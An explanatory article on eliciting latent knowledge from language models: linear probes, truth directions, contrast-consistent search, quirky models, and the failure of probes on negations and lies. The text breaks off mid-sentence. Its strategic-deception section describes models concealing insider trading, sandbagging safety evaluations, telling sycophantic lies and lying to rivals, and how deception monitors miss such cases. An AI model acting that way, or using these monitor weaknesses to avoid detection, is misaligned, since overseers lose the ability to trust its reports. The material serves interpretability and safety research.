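# Nonlinear and topological alternatives to linear probes for eliciting latent knowledge

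## What does it mean to read a model's knowledge from its activations?

Latent knowledge is information that a machine-learning model holds internally, whether or not its output reports it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of extracting that information reliably, even when nobody can trust the model's output. For language models, the usual tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each of the model's activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer) by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Linear probes take little compute and are often accurate, but they work only if the information lies along a straight direction in the activations. Researchers have proposed nonlinear and topological methods for cases where it may not.

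### The problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video after tampering, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, even though the video shows a diamond safe on its pedestal. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is to find a way to make the system report what happened in the room.

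Language models offer real cases on a smaller scale. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave 1,200 logic exercises to Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Each exercise listed some premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed (YES or NO). Half the conclusions were valid. The rest were made invalid by a single edit, usually a switch between "is" and "is not". The model answered YES every time, so it scored exactly 50%. Villuri and colleagues then trained linear probes on the model's activations and tested them on logical structures absent from the training data. When one valid and one invalid conclusion were picked at random, the probes scored the valid one higher about 96% of the time.

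### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that after layer ℓ the vector for a token is

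h_ℓ = h_0 + (all attention updates up to layer ℓ) + (all feed-forward updates up to layer ℓ)

where h_0 is the vector the token started with. This running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe it as a shared channel that every part of the model reads from and writes to. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, it has 8,192 entries.

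To find out whether a model represents a statement as true, researchers usually read the activation at the last token. Each token's activation in these models can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so in "The earth is round", only the activation at "round" can reflect the whole sentence. Probe performance also depends on the layer. In Qwen3-0.6B, probes on the first few layers did little better than guessing, and performance levelled off only around layer 16.

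### The linear probe

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length d, and b is a constant. A positive score means "true" and a negative one "false". Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. If true and false statements in some dataset separate along a direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

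There are several ways to choose w and b from labelled statements. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The mean-difference probe, which *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls mass-mean probing, computes w directly. It sets w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation for the true statements and μ₀ is the average for the false ones. A natural choice for b makes the score zero halfway between the two averages.

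An invented example shows the difference. Each activation has two entries, and each of three topics has one true and one false statement. The first entry is 3 higher for the true statement than for the false one on the same topic, and changing the topic shifts both entries together.

| Statement | Activation (h₁, h₂) | Mean-difference score: 3h₁ − 13.5 | Alternative score: h₁ − h₂ − 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
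| True, topic A | (4, 1) | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| True, topic B | (6, 3) | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| True, topic C | (8, 5) | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| False, topic A | (1, 1) | −10.5 | −1.5 |
| False, topic B | (3, 3) | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| False, topic C | (5, 5) | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The true statements average (6, 3) and the false ones (3, 3), so the mean-difference weights are (3, 0). That probe classifies four of the six statements correctly, but it misclassifies the true statement on topic A and the false one on topic C because it ignores the spread that topic causes. Logistic regression, run long enough on these points, tends towards the direction (1, −1), which subtracts out the topic and classifies all six correctly. This better probe depends on the second entry, even though that entry alone carries no information about truth, since it takes the values 1, 3 and 5 in both classes.

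The standard measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Pairing each true statement in the table with each false one gives nine pairs. The mean-difference probe orders all of them correctly except true A and false C, so its AUROC is 8/9 (about 0.89). The alternative probe has an AUROC of 1.

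AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the constant b does not affect it. This explains much of the Qwen case. Before a model outputs a word, it computes a score for every possible word. Villuri and colleagues found that the gap between the YES and NO scores ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, but all the gaps fell on the YES side of the cutoff. Moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe. Much of what looks like hidden knowledge may therefore result from a badly placed cutoff, and a fair test of a probe compares it with the model's output scores as well as its final answer.

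A high AUROC on statements like those in the training set is also weak evidence for the purposes of ELK. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to err whenever a certain name appears in the prompt. Their paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, identifies the main difficulty as finding patterns that still hold on questions whose answers people cannot check. Researchers therefore measure transfer, which is a method's performance on a dataset, task or model other than the one it was fitted on. For example, they might train a probe on statements about cities and test it on statements about Spanish vocabulary, or train it on easy questions and test it on hard ones.

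Researchers can also check whether a probe itself creates the pattern it appears to find. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and fitted four kinds of probe to statements about animals. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four when the model had its trained weights.

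### Present, readable and used

A successful probe invites the conclusion that the model "knows" the answer. That runs together three separate claims.

The weakest claim is that the information is present in the activation, meaning that some calculation, however complicated, could recover it. A stronger claim is that the information is linearly readable, meaning that a weighted sum of the activation's values is enough. If two true statements lie at opposite corners of a square and two false ones lie at the other corners, the information is present because each point's position determines whether its statement is true. But it isn't linearly readable, because no straight line separates the true statements from the false ones, so no linear probe can classify all four correctly.

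Information can be hard to read linearly even when the model stores it linearly. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions, chosen from m possible features with at most k active at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated how many entries the vector needs for a decoder to recover every feature. For a nonlinear decoder, the number grows in proportion to k·log(m/k). For linear probes, it must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k)·log(m/k). Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the entries needed for a nonlinear decoder and nearly quadruples those needed for linear probes. These are worst-case results about what a vector can hold. They allow for information that only a nonlinear method can read, but they don't establish that any real model stores truth that way.

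The third claim is that the model uses the information, so that changing it would change the output. Probe accuracy is not evidence for this. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested questions with about 50 candidate answers each. A linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, so in those trials the answer was present in the activations but did not determine the output.

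Researchers have to intervene on a model's activations to test whether it uses the information a probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits an activation into thousands of separate features. It ranked these features by how strongly the probe weighs them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists. Removing features high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets that only the probe weighed heavily flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The probe therefore read a mixture of features, and much of that mixture had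 little to do with the model's answer.

In the invented example, the best directions for reading and writing truth also differ. The best direction for reading it is (1, −1), but a push along that direction changes the topic as well. Adding (3, 0) to a false statement's activation turns it into the activation of the true statement on the same topic, so (3, 0) is the best direction for writing truth. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this pattern in three models, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that changed behaviour most lay closer to the mean difference than the directions best for reading the concept did.

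A model can also use information that it does not report. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained models to act on a piece of information, such as the user's gender, and to deny having it when asked.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probing is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode features as directions in activation space. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, pointed out that people use the phrase for both a weak claim, that some of the features a model uses are directions, and a strong claim, that all or nearly all of them are. Smith considered the weak claim well supported and the strong one speculative.

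Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neither the strong nor the weak form of the hypothesis is much use scientifically. Counterexamples count against the strong form, since some models represent the days of the week in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because it claims only that some features are linear, without saying which. They say a claim becomes testable once it names a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The claim then holds if some linear map predicts the feature from the activations at that layer with an average error below a stated tolerance. Whether the model uses the representation is a separate question, and answering it requires an intervention.

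A linear probe's accuracy can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues cite a small model trained on games of Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which seemed to suggest a nonlinear code. When researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that someone chose the wrong label. Claims about truth need the same care, because "models encode truth linearly" is too vague to test. Bao and colleagues tested a more specific claim, that a linear probe at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B separates true from false statements about animals.

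### What a "truth" probe may track

Truth is an especially ambiguous label. A probe that separates true from false statements may be tracking what is true in the world, what the model represents as true, what the model is about to output, or what the user expects to hear. All four coincide for "Paris is in France", so a probe trained on such statements will score well whichever one it tracks.

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe trained to detect truth may instead detect another property that fits the labels. People can only label statements whose truth is already clear to them, and on those statements "true" agrees almost perfectly with "true and commonly believed", "easy to verify online" and even "believed by person X". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that a truth probe might pick up coherence or likelihood.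 Training also fits the probe's probabilities to the labels rather than to any confidence inside the model, so an output of 0.9 doesn't mean that the model is 90% confident.

Better datasets can distinguish the candidates. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) first asked a model science and mathematics questions without further context, and treated its answers as what it takes to be true. They then repeated the questions with a short biography of a user, such as someone with a doctorate in mathematics, who favours a different answer. When the model switched, its output matched the user's expectation but not its own earlier answer, and either answer could be factually wrong. In another dataset, the prompt instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements went against expectation.

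What the model takes to be true is the hardest of the four to determine, because no one can observe it directly. An answer given without pressure is a proxy for it. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They argue that keeping track of what is true could well help a model predict text, and that whether a given model does so is an empirical question.

The ambiguity is most dangerous in the vault example. Christiano and colleagues imagine training a reporter, an add-on that answers questions from the system's internal computation, on situations simple enough for people to label. One possible reporter translates what the system has computed into human terms. Another predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two give identical answers throughout training and differ only when the video is misleading. A more powerful probe does not remove this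 ambiguity, because the labels it learns from also fit both reporters.

The alternatives to linear probes fall into three families. Flexible classifiers, such as small neural networks, replace the weighted sum with a function that can produce a curved boundary between true and false. Methods based on local geometry measure the dimension and curvature of the region where activations lie. Topological methods record the clusters, loops and cavities that activations form, or the shape of the connections between tokens.

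## What shows that truth is encoded along straight directions?

Linear probes already do well on simple facts, so any alternative has to improve on them. Most experiments show only that a weighted sum of activations separates true from false statements in some dataset. A few show that pushing activations along a direction changes the model's answers, and one small theoretical model gives a reason to expect such a direction. None of this shows that everything a model represents about truth is linear.

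### City names, Spanish words and numbers

Marks and Tegmark provided much of the early evidence in 2023, using Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote short, uncontroversial statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y". They made further datasets by negating these statements with "not" or joining two of them with "and" or "or".

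Marks and Tegmark's first result came from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, without using labels. In the 13B and 70B models, the top two directions separated true from false statements within the templated datasets. Marks and Tegmark had kept almost everything except truth constant within each dataset, so truth was likely to be the main source of variation. In ordinary text, topic and style would vary too.

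Transfer between topics is stronger evidence. Probes fitted on comparisons of numbers correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary in the two larger models, whichever fitting method Marks and Tegmark used. The probes might have been detecting how probable a text is rather than whether it is true, but negated statements help distinguish the two, because the more probable ones tend to be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Across the negated Spanish statements, truth and log probability were correlated at −0.89. Probes that Marks and Tegmark fitted to distinguish probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind.

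The directions for different datasets did not always line up. At layer 12 of the 13B model, the axis separating true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the axis for their negations, and the two aligned only in later layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found a similar dependence on depth in newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for simple city facts were nearly perfect from layer 4, while the truth of arithmetic statements became readable only in much later layers. City probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, but those from the middle layers ranked them correctly.

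Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these directions. They scaled each probe's direction so that adding it would raise the average false statement's score to that of the average true statement. They added it to the activations of false Spanish statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and had the model label each statement TRUE or FALSE. An effect of 0 means the model's labels did not change. An effect of 1 means it labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled unmodified true ones, or the reverse.

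| Probe | Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Mean difference | Cities and negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | Probable and improbable text | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Mean difference | Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

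The second row provides the causal evidence, since a direction learned from statements about cities changed how the model judged statements about Spanish vocabulary. The last row shows that a strong effect on outputs doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. A direction learned from probable and improbable text also had a large effect, although it classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements.

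A direction that predicts truth across many domains need not be one that the model uses. Ying and colleagues found that steering along domain-specific directions raised a model's confidence in correct answers, while steering along a direction shared by all domains made performance slightly worse.

### Models trained to err for Bob

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a probe can tell true statements from false ones. ELK also needs a probe that keeps working when the model's own answers are wrong. To try to measure this, Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" but follow a rule that produces systematic mistakes when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as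 in "37 + 15 = 62".

The hardest test combined two changes. Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and applied them to the hardest quarter in Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check only easy answers and the model is wrong about the hard ones. They reported the share of a performance gap that each probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

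The floor, an average AUROC of 0.53, came from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. The ceiling, 0.87, came from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. Logistic regression on the final token of the prompt recovered 68% of the gap between them, and the mean-difference probe recovered 69%. The best method applied logistic regression to a pair of activations, one computed with the true answer appended to the prompt and one with the false answer. It recovered 75% of the gap, an AUROC of about 0.79. Without the jump in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%.

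The correct answer remained largely readable in Bob's contexts, where the model gave a wrong one. When Mallen and colleagues used correct labels from those contexts, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.862 there, compared with 0.867 in Alice's contexts. Most of the loss in the hard test therefore arose because the probe had been fitted elsewhere, not because the knowledge was no longer linearly encoded. Since the probe trained on Bob's contexts was also linear, the experiment could not have revealed any further knowledge that only a nonlinear method can read.

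Whether a probe tracked the correct answer depended heavily on the layer. In Alice's contexts the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe trained on them could learn to track either. When the name changed to Bob, probes on middle layers mostly kept tracking the correct answer, while probes on later layers were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on familiar data.

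Probes on late layers can be badly misleading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A final-layer probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the bit was still linearly readable. However, the prompt included the bit explicitly, so the probe may only have detected a copy of the input, which is easier than recovering something the model worked out.

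The quirky models have a similar weakness, since researchers used light fine-tuning to make them err, which may leave the original knowledge unusually easy to find. Full fine-tuning lowered the average share recovered only slightly, from 56% to 53%. Varying the wording of the prompts lowered it more, from 63% to 41% on Mistral 7B.

### Finding a direction without labels

All the probes so far learned from labels, but the questions that matter most for ELK are the ones people cannot label. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which is designed to work without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

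The method turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activation for each. The most obvious difference between the two is the final word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and does the same for "No". A linear probe followed by the logistic function then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

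loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. CCS needs no labels because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. It also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", and in their evaluation Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation was more accurate.

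Excluding one model that had trained on most of the test datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with the cutoff adjusted so that half the answers fell on each side, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. In a test closer to the aim of ELK, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the UnifiedQA model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

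Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-no property of the questions satisfies the loss as well as truth does. For example, let h be 1 if the question contains the letter q and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term is [h − h]² = 0. The second term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h.

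In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the proof shows such a probe exists, but not that a linear function of real activations can produce it. Their experiments address this gap. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS then classified the sentiment of the reviews no better than chance, and in many runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS learned to predict that opinion.

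It is odd that a linear probe can do this, because to get a low loss it has to score the "positive" version higher when the prompt ends in "Banana" and the "negative" version higher when it ends in "Shed". That is the square arrangement from the earlier example, which no straight line can divide. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the post by Farquhar and colleagues, explained in reply to a reader that the model computes this combination of the two features and gives it its own direction. He added that the team's plots of the activations fit this explanation. If so, models make many arbitrary combinations linearly readable, and finding a direction for some property is weaker evidence than it looks.

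CCS also did worse than the supervised probes on the quirky models. It recovered 54% of the gap in the hardest test and only 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the data, as its inventors intended. But CCS rarely switched to tracking Bob's answers, and its score on familiar data predicted its score on new data well. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to build on CCS by adding labels and a requirement that paraphrases get similar scores. Averaged over all layers, the best version reached an AUROC of 0.648 in the hardest test, compared with 0.63 for the plain mean-difference probe, and the group called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. CCS does show that directions related to truth are often prominent enough to find without labels, but it doesn't guarantee that the direction it finds is one of them.

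### Why a model might learn a truth direction

Language models are trained to predict text, including false text, so it is not obvious why they would keep track of truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that doing so improves prediction because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. In a collection of annotated news articles, 2.1% of the events with a definite label were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random.

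One test of this idea uses very simple training sequences of the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "France's capital, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ both attributes in a sequence are correct, and otherwise both are random.

Suppose the model has memorised every correct attribute and has to predict y′. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ every time. If it checks whether y was correct, it can be almost certain of y′ after a true pair and spread its bets evenly after a false one. When there are many possible attributes, checking saves on average

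H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits of prediction error. The saving is largest, at one bit, when half the sequences are true. At ρ = 0.99 it is only about 0.08 bits, but that is still enough for training to act on.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a transformer with a single attention layer can do the checking. When the layer processes "France's capital", it adds a prediction of "Paris" to the running total and subtracts the vector for France. When it processes an attribute, it subtracts the prediction of that attribute and adds the vector for the subject it belongs to. These terms cancel after "France's capital, Paris", but after "France's capital, Rome" four remain: plus Paris, minus Rome, minus France and plus Italy. If every term has length 1, the squared length of the total is 0 for the true pair and 4 for the false one.

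At this stage truth shows up as a difference in vector length, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe on the attribute token can separate true from false. The transformer then normalises the vector by dividing it by its length. Because the vector is shorter after a true pair, this step enlarges whatever remains, including the prediction of the next attribute, so the model becomes more confident. It also enlarges any component that all sequences share, such as the marker for the token's position. That component is now larger for true sequences than for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them with a cutoff.

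Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parts of a one-layer model, with ρ = 0.99 and 512 subjects, and found that it learned in two phases. In the first 1,000 batches, the model memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even after a false pair. Nothing else seemed to change until around batch 7,500, when true and false sequences abruptly became linearly separable. At about the same time, the model stopped predicting the correct attributes with near certainty after false pairs. This order makes sense because a model can't distinguish wrong attributes from right ones until it has learned the right ones. The separation never appeared when every training sequence was true.

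Small transformers trained on short English sentences went through the same two phases. Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model, behaved partly as the theory predicts. The correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the mean difference between true and false activations tended to raise that probability again.

The theory gives a reason to expect a linear truth signal, but Ravfogel and colleagues call their mechanism one of possibly several and don't claim that large models use it. In their toy setting, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject in training, so a misconception repeated often enough would count as true.

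### Strategic deception

A safety monitor has to detect when a model misleads someone for a purpose, which is very different from labelling statements about cities as true or false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear probe for this on Llama-3.3-70B. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the training data were simple facts, each presented twice as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one. The probe was trained to distinguish the two cases. It was not given the last five tokens of a reply, so it couldn't simply check whether the finished statement was true. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe on the same model by applying logistic regression to the activations after layer 22.

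The probe was trained on one-line facts but tested on much richer cases, including one in which the model concealed insider trading and another in which it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Jayabahu gives the probe's AUROC on these kinds of tests as 0.96 to 0.999, which is impressive transfer from simple training data. However, Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies, and that follow-up work found such probes flagging fiction and role-play.

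Almost everything a monitor reads is harmless, so at a false-positive rate of just 1%, a monitor that checks 100,000 honest replies a day raises 1,000 false alarms. A monitor should therefore be judged by how much deception it catches at that rate or below. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that it catches much, because AUROC averages over all possible cutoffs. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents working under pressure, a linear probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases with the cutoff set for 2% false positives, and only 18.9% with the cutoff set for 1%.

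Transfer also depends on the model and the kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B and got an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game where the prompt told the model to lie, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset of lies told under pressure. When they trained a separate linear probe on each dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Linear probes could therefore detect deception in nearly every setting, but a direction that worked in one often failed in another.

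Even a single setting can have many usable directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo and Yoo (2025) fitted linear probes to arguments for correct and incorrect answers and reached accuracies above 90% on the best models. They then projected out the directions they had found and searched the remaining activations for more. They found about 20 directions that carried information about deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

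## Why do linear truth probes fail on some statements and lies?

A linear probe may work on one dataset and fail on another because the model encodes truth nonlinearly, or because the probe learned the wrong direction. Fitting a new linear probe on both datasets at once can help distinguish these explanations. The new probe will fail if no single direction separates true from false across both datasets, but if the old probe had only learned the wrong direction, the new one can succeed on held-out examples from both.

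### Negated statements

In an early example from 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that classifiers trained on affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", did badly on negated ones. Bao and colleagues point out that these classifiers included a small neural network. It could draw a curved boundary but still failed on negated statements.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained it with two straight directions. They model the activation for a statement as

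h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

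An invented example with μ = (0, 0), t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2) shows what goes wrong.

| Statement | Activation (h₁, h₂) | Probe fitted on affirmative statements: 2h₁ + 4h₂ | Probe fitted on all four: 2h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

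The mean-difference probe fitted on the affirmative statements has weights (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). It relies mostly on the second entry, which is positive whenever the sentence pairs Paris with France, so it misclassifies both negated statements. The mean-difference probe fitted on the negated statements has weights (2, −4). Adding the two sets of weights cancels the polarity-sensitive part and leaves (4, 0), the general direction. Subtracting the second set from the first leaves (0, 8), the polarity-sensitive direction. A probe that uses only the general direction can classify all four statements correctly.

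Bürger and his co-authors found this two-dimensional pattern in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. According to *Truth is Universal*, a probe that estimates both directions from simple statements was 95% accurate at detecting lies a model told in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. A reader asked whether the general direction might be a mixture of features that would no longer occur together in new data. Bürger replied that the team couldn't rule this out, although the direction had generalized to new topics, new types of statement and the realistic scenarios.

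A model might not have a general truth direction. The truth of "Paris is not in Japan" depends on whether the city and country match and whether the sentence contains a negation. If the model stored only those two facts, each along its own direction, true statements would sit at opposite corners of a square, and no linear probe could separate them from the false ones. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three orthogonal directions in Llama-2: one for truth, one for whether the city and country match, and one for negation. Llama-2 had therefore combined the two facts and represented the result along a separate direction.

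That combination takes several layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%, but by the middle layers the general direction explained more. A linear probe that reverses on negated statements in an early layer may therefore be correctly reading a model that has mostly computed the match but not yet the truth. A nonlinear probe could combine the match and the negation itself, so its success would be weak evidence that the model had already combined them.

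### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues went beyond negation and tested five kinds of true and false statements on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical (such as the contrapositive of an implication), fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical (judgements of whether an action is wrong). They fitted logistic regression to the activations at layer 33, averaged over the tokens of each reply.

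A probe fitted on any one of the five kinds of statement had an AUROC above 0.95 on that kind and also transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe fitted on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two datasets of lies.

One dataset contained sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own earlier answer to agree with a user. Ying and colleagues paired each lie with an honest reply to the same question from a user with the same biography. The two exchanges differed only in the user's preferred answer and the model's final answer. The model agreed with the user in both, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting agreement.

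In the other dataset, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 on this dataset, but the probes scored 0.55. This suggests that they responded to a mixture of literal truth and conformity with the prompt, which are indistinguishable in ordinary statements of fact, rather than simply failing to detect truth. A probe fitted on this dataset scored about 0.28 when tested on the five kinds of ordinary statement.

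Ying and colleagues then fitted a linear probe on all the domains together. On each domain, it performed about as well as the best probe fitted on a single domain. One direction therefore worked across all of them, but the probes trained on narrower data had not found it.

A linear probe's weights can add together several directions, each useful in its own domain. Success on held-out examples from those domains therefore doesn't show that the probe represents one concept of truth, or that it will work on a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained probe.

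Post-training, which turns a text-prediction model into a chat assistant, seems to contribute to the failure on sycophancy. Probes fitted on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed the same pattern only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the comparison doesn't show that the shift causes the sycophancy.

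### When do two probes point the same way?

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In experiments by Ying and colleagues, this cosine was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with almost perfect transfer. The cosine is misleading because it weights every entry of the activation equally, while the activations vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly along a direction in which the data barely vary, with almost no effect on their scores.

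Ying and colleagues corrected for this with the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

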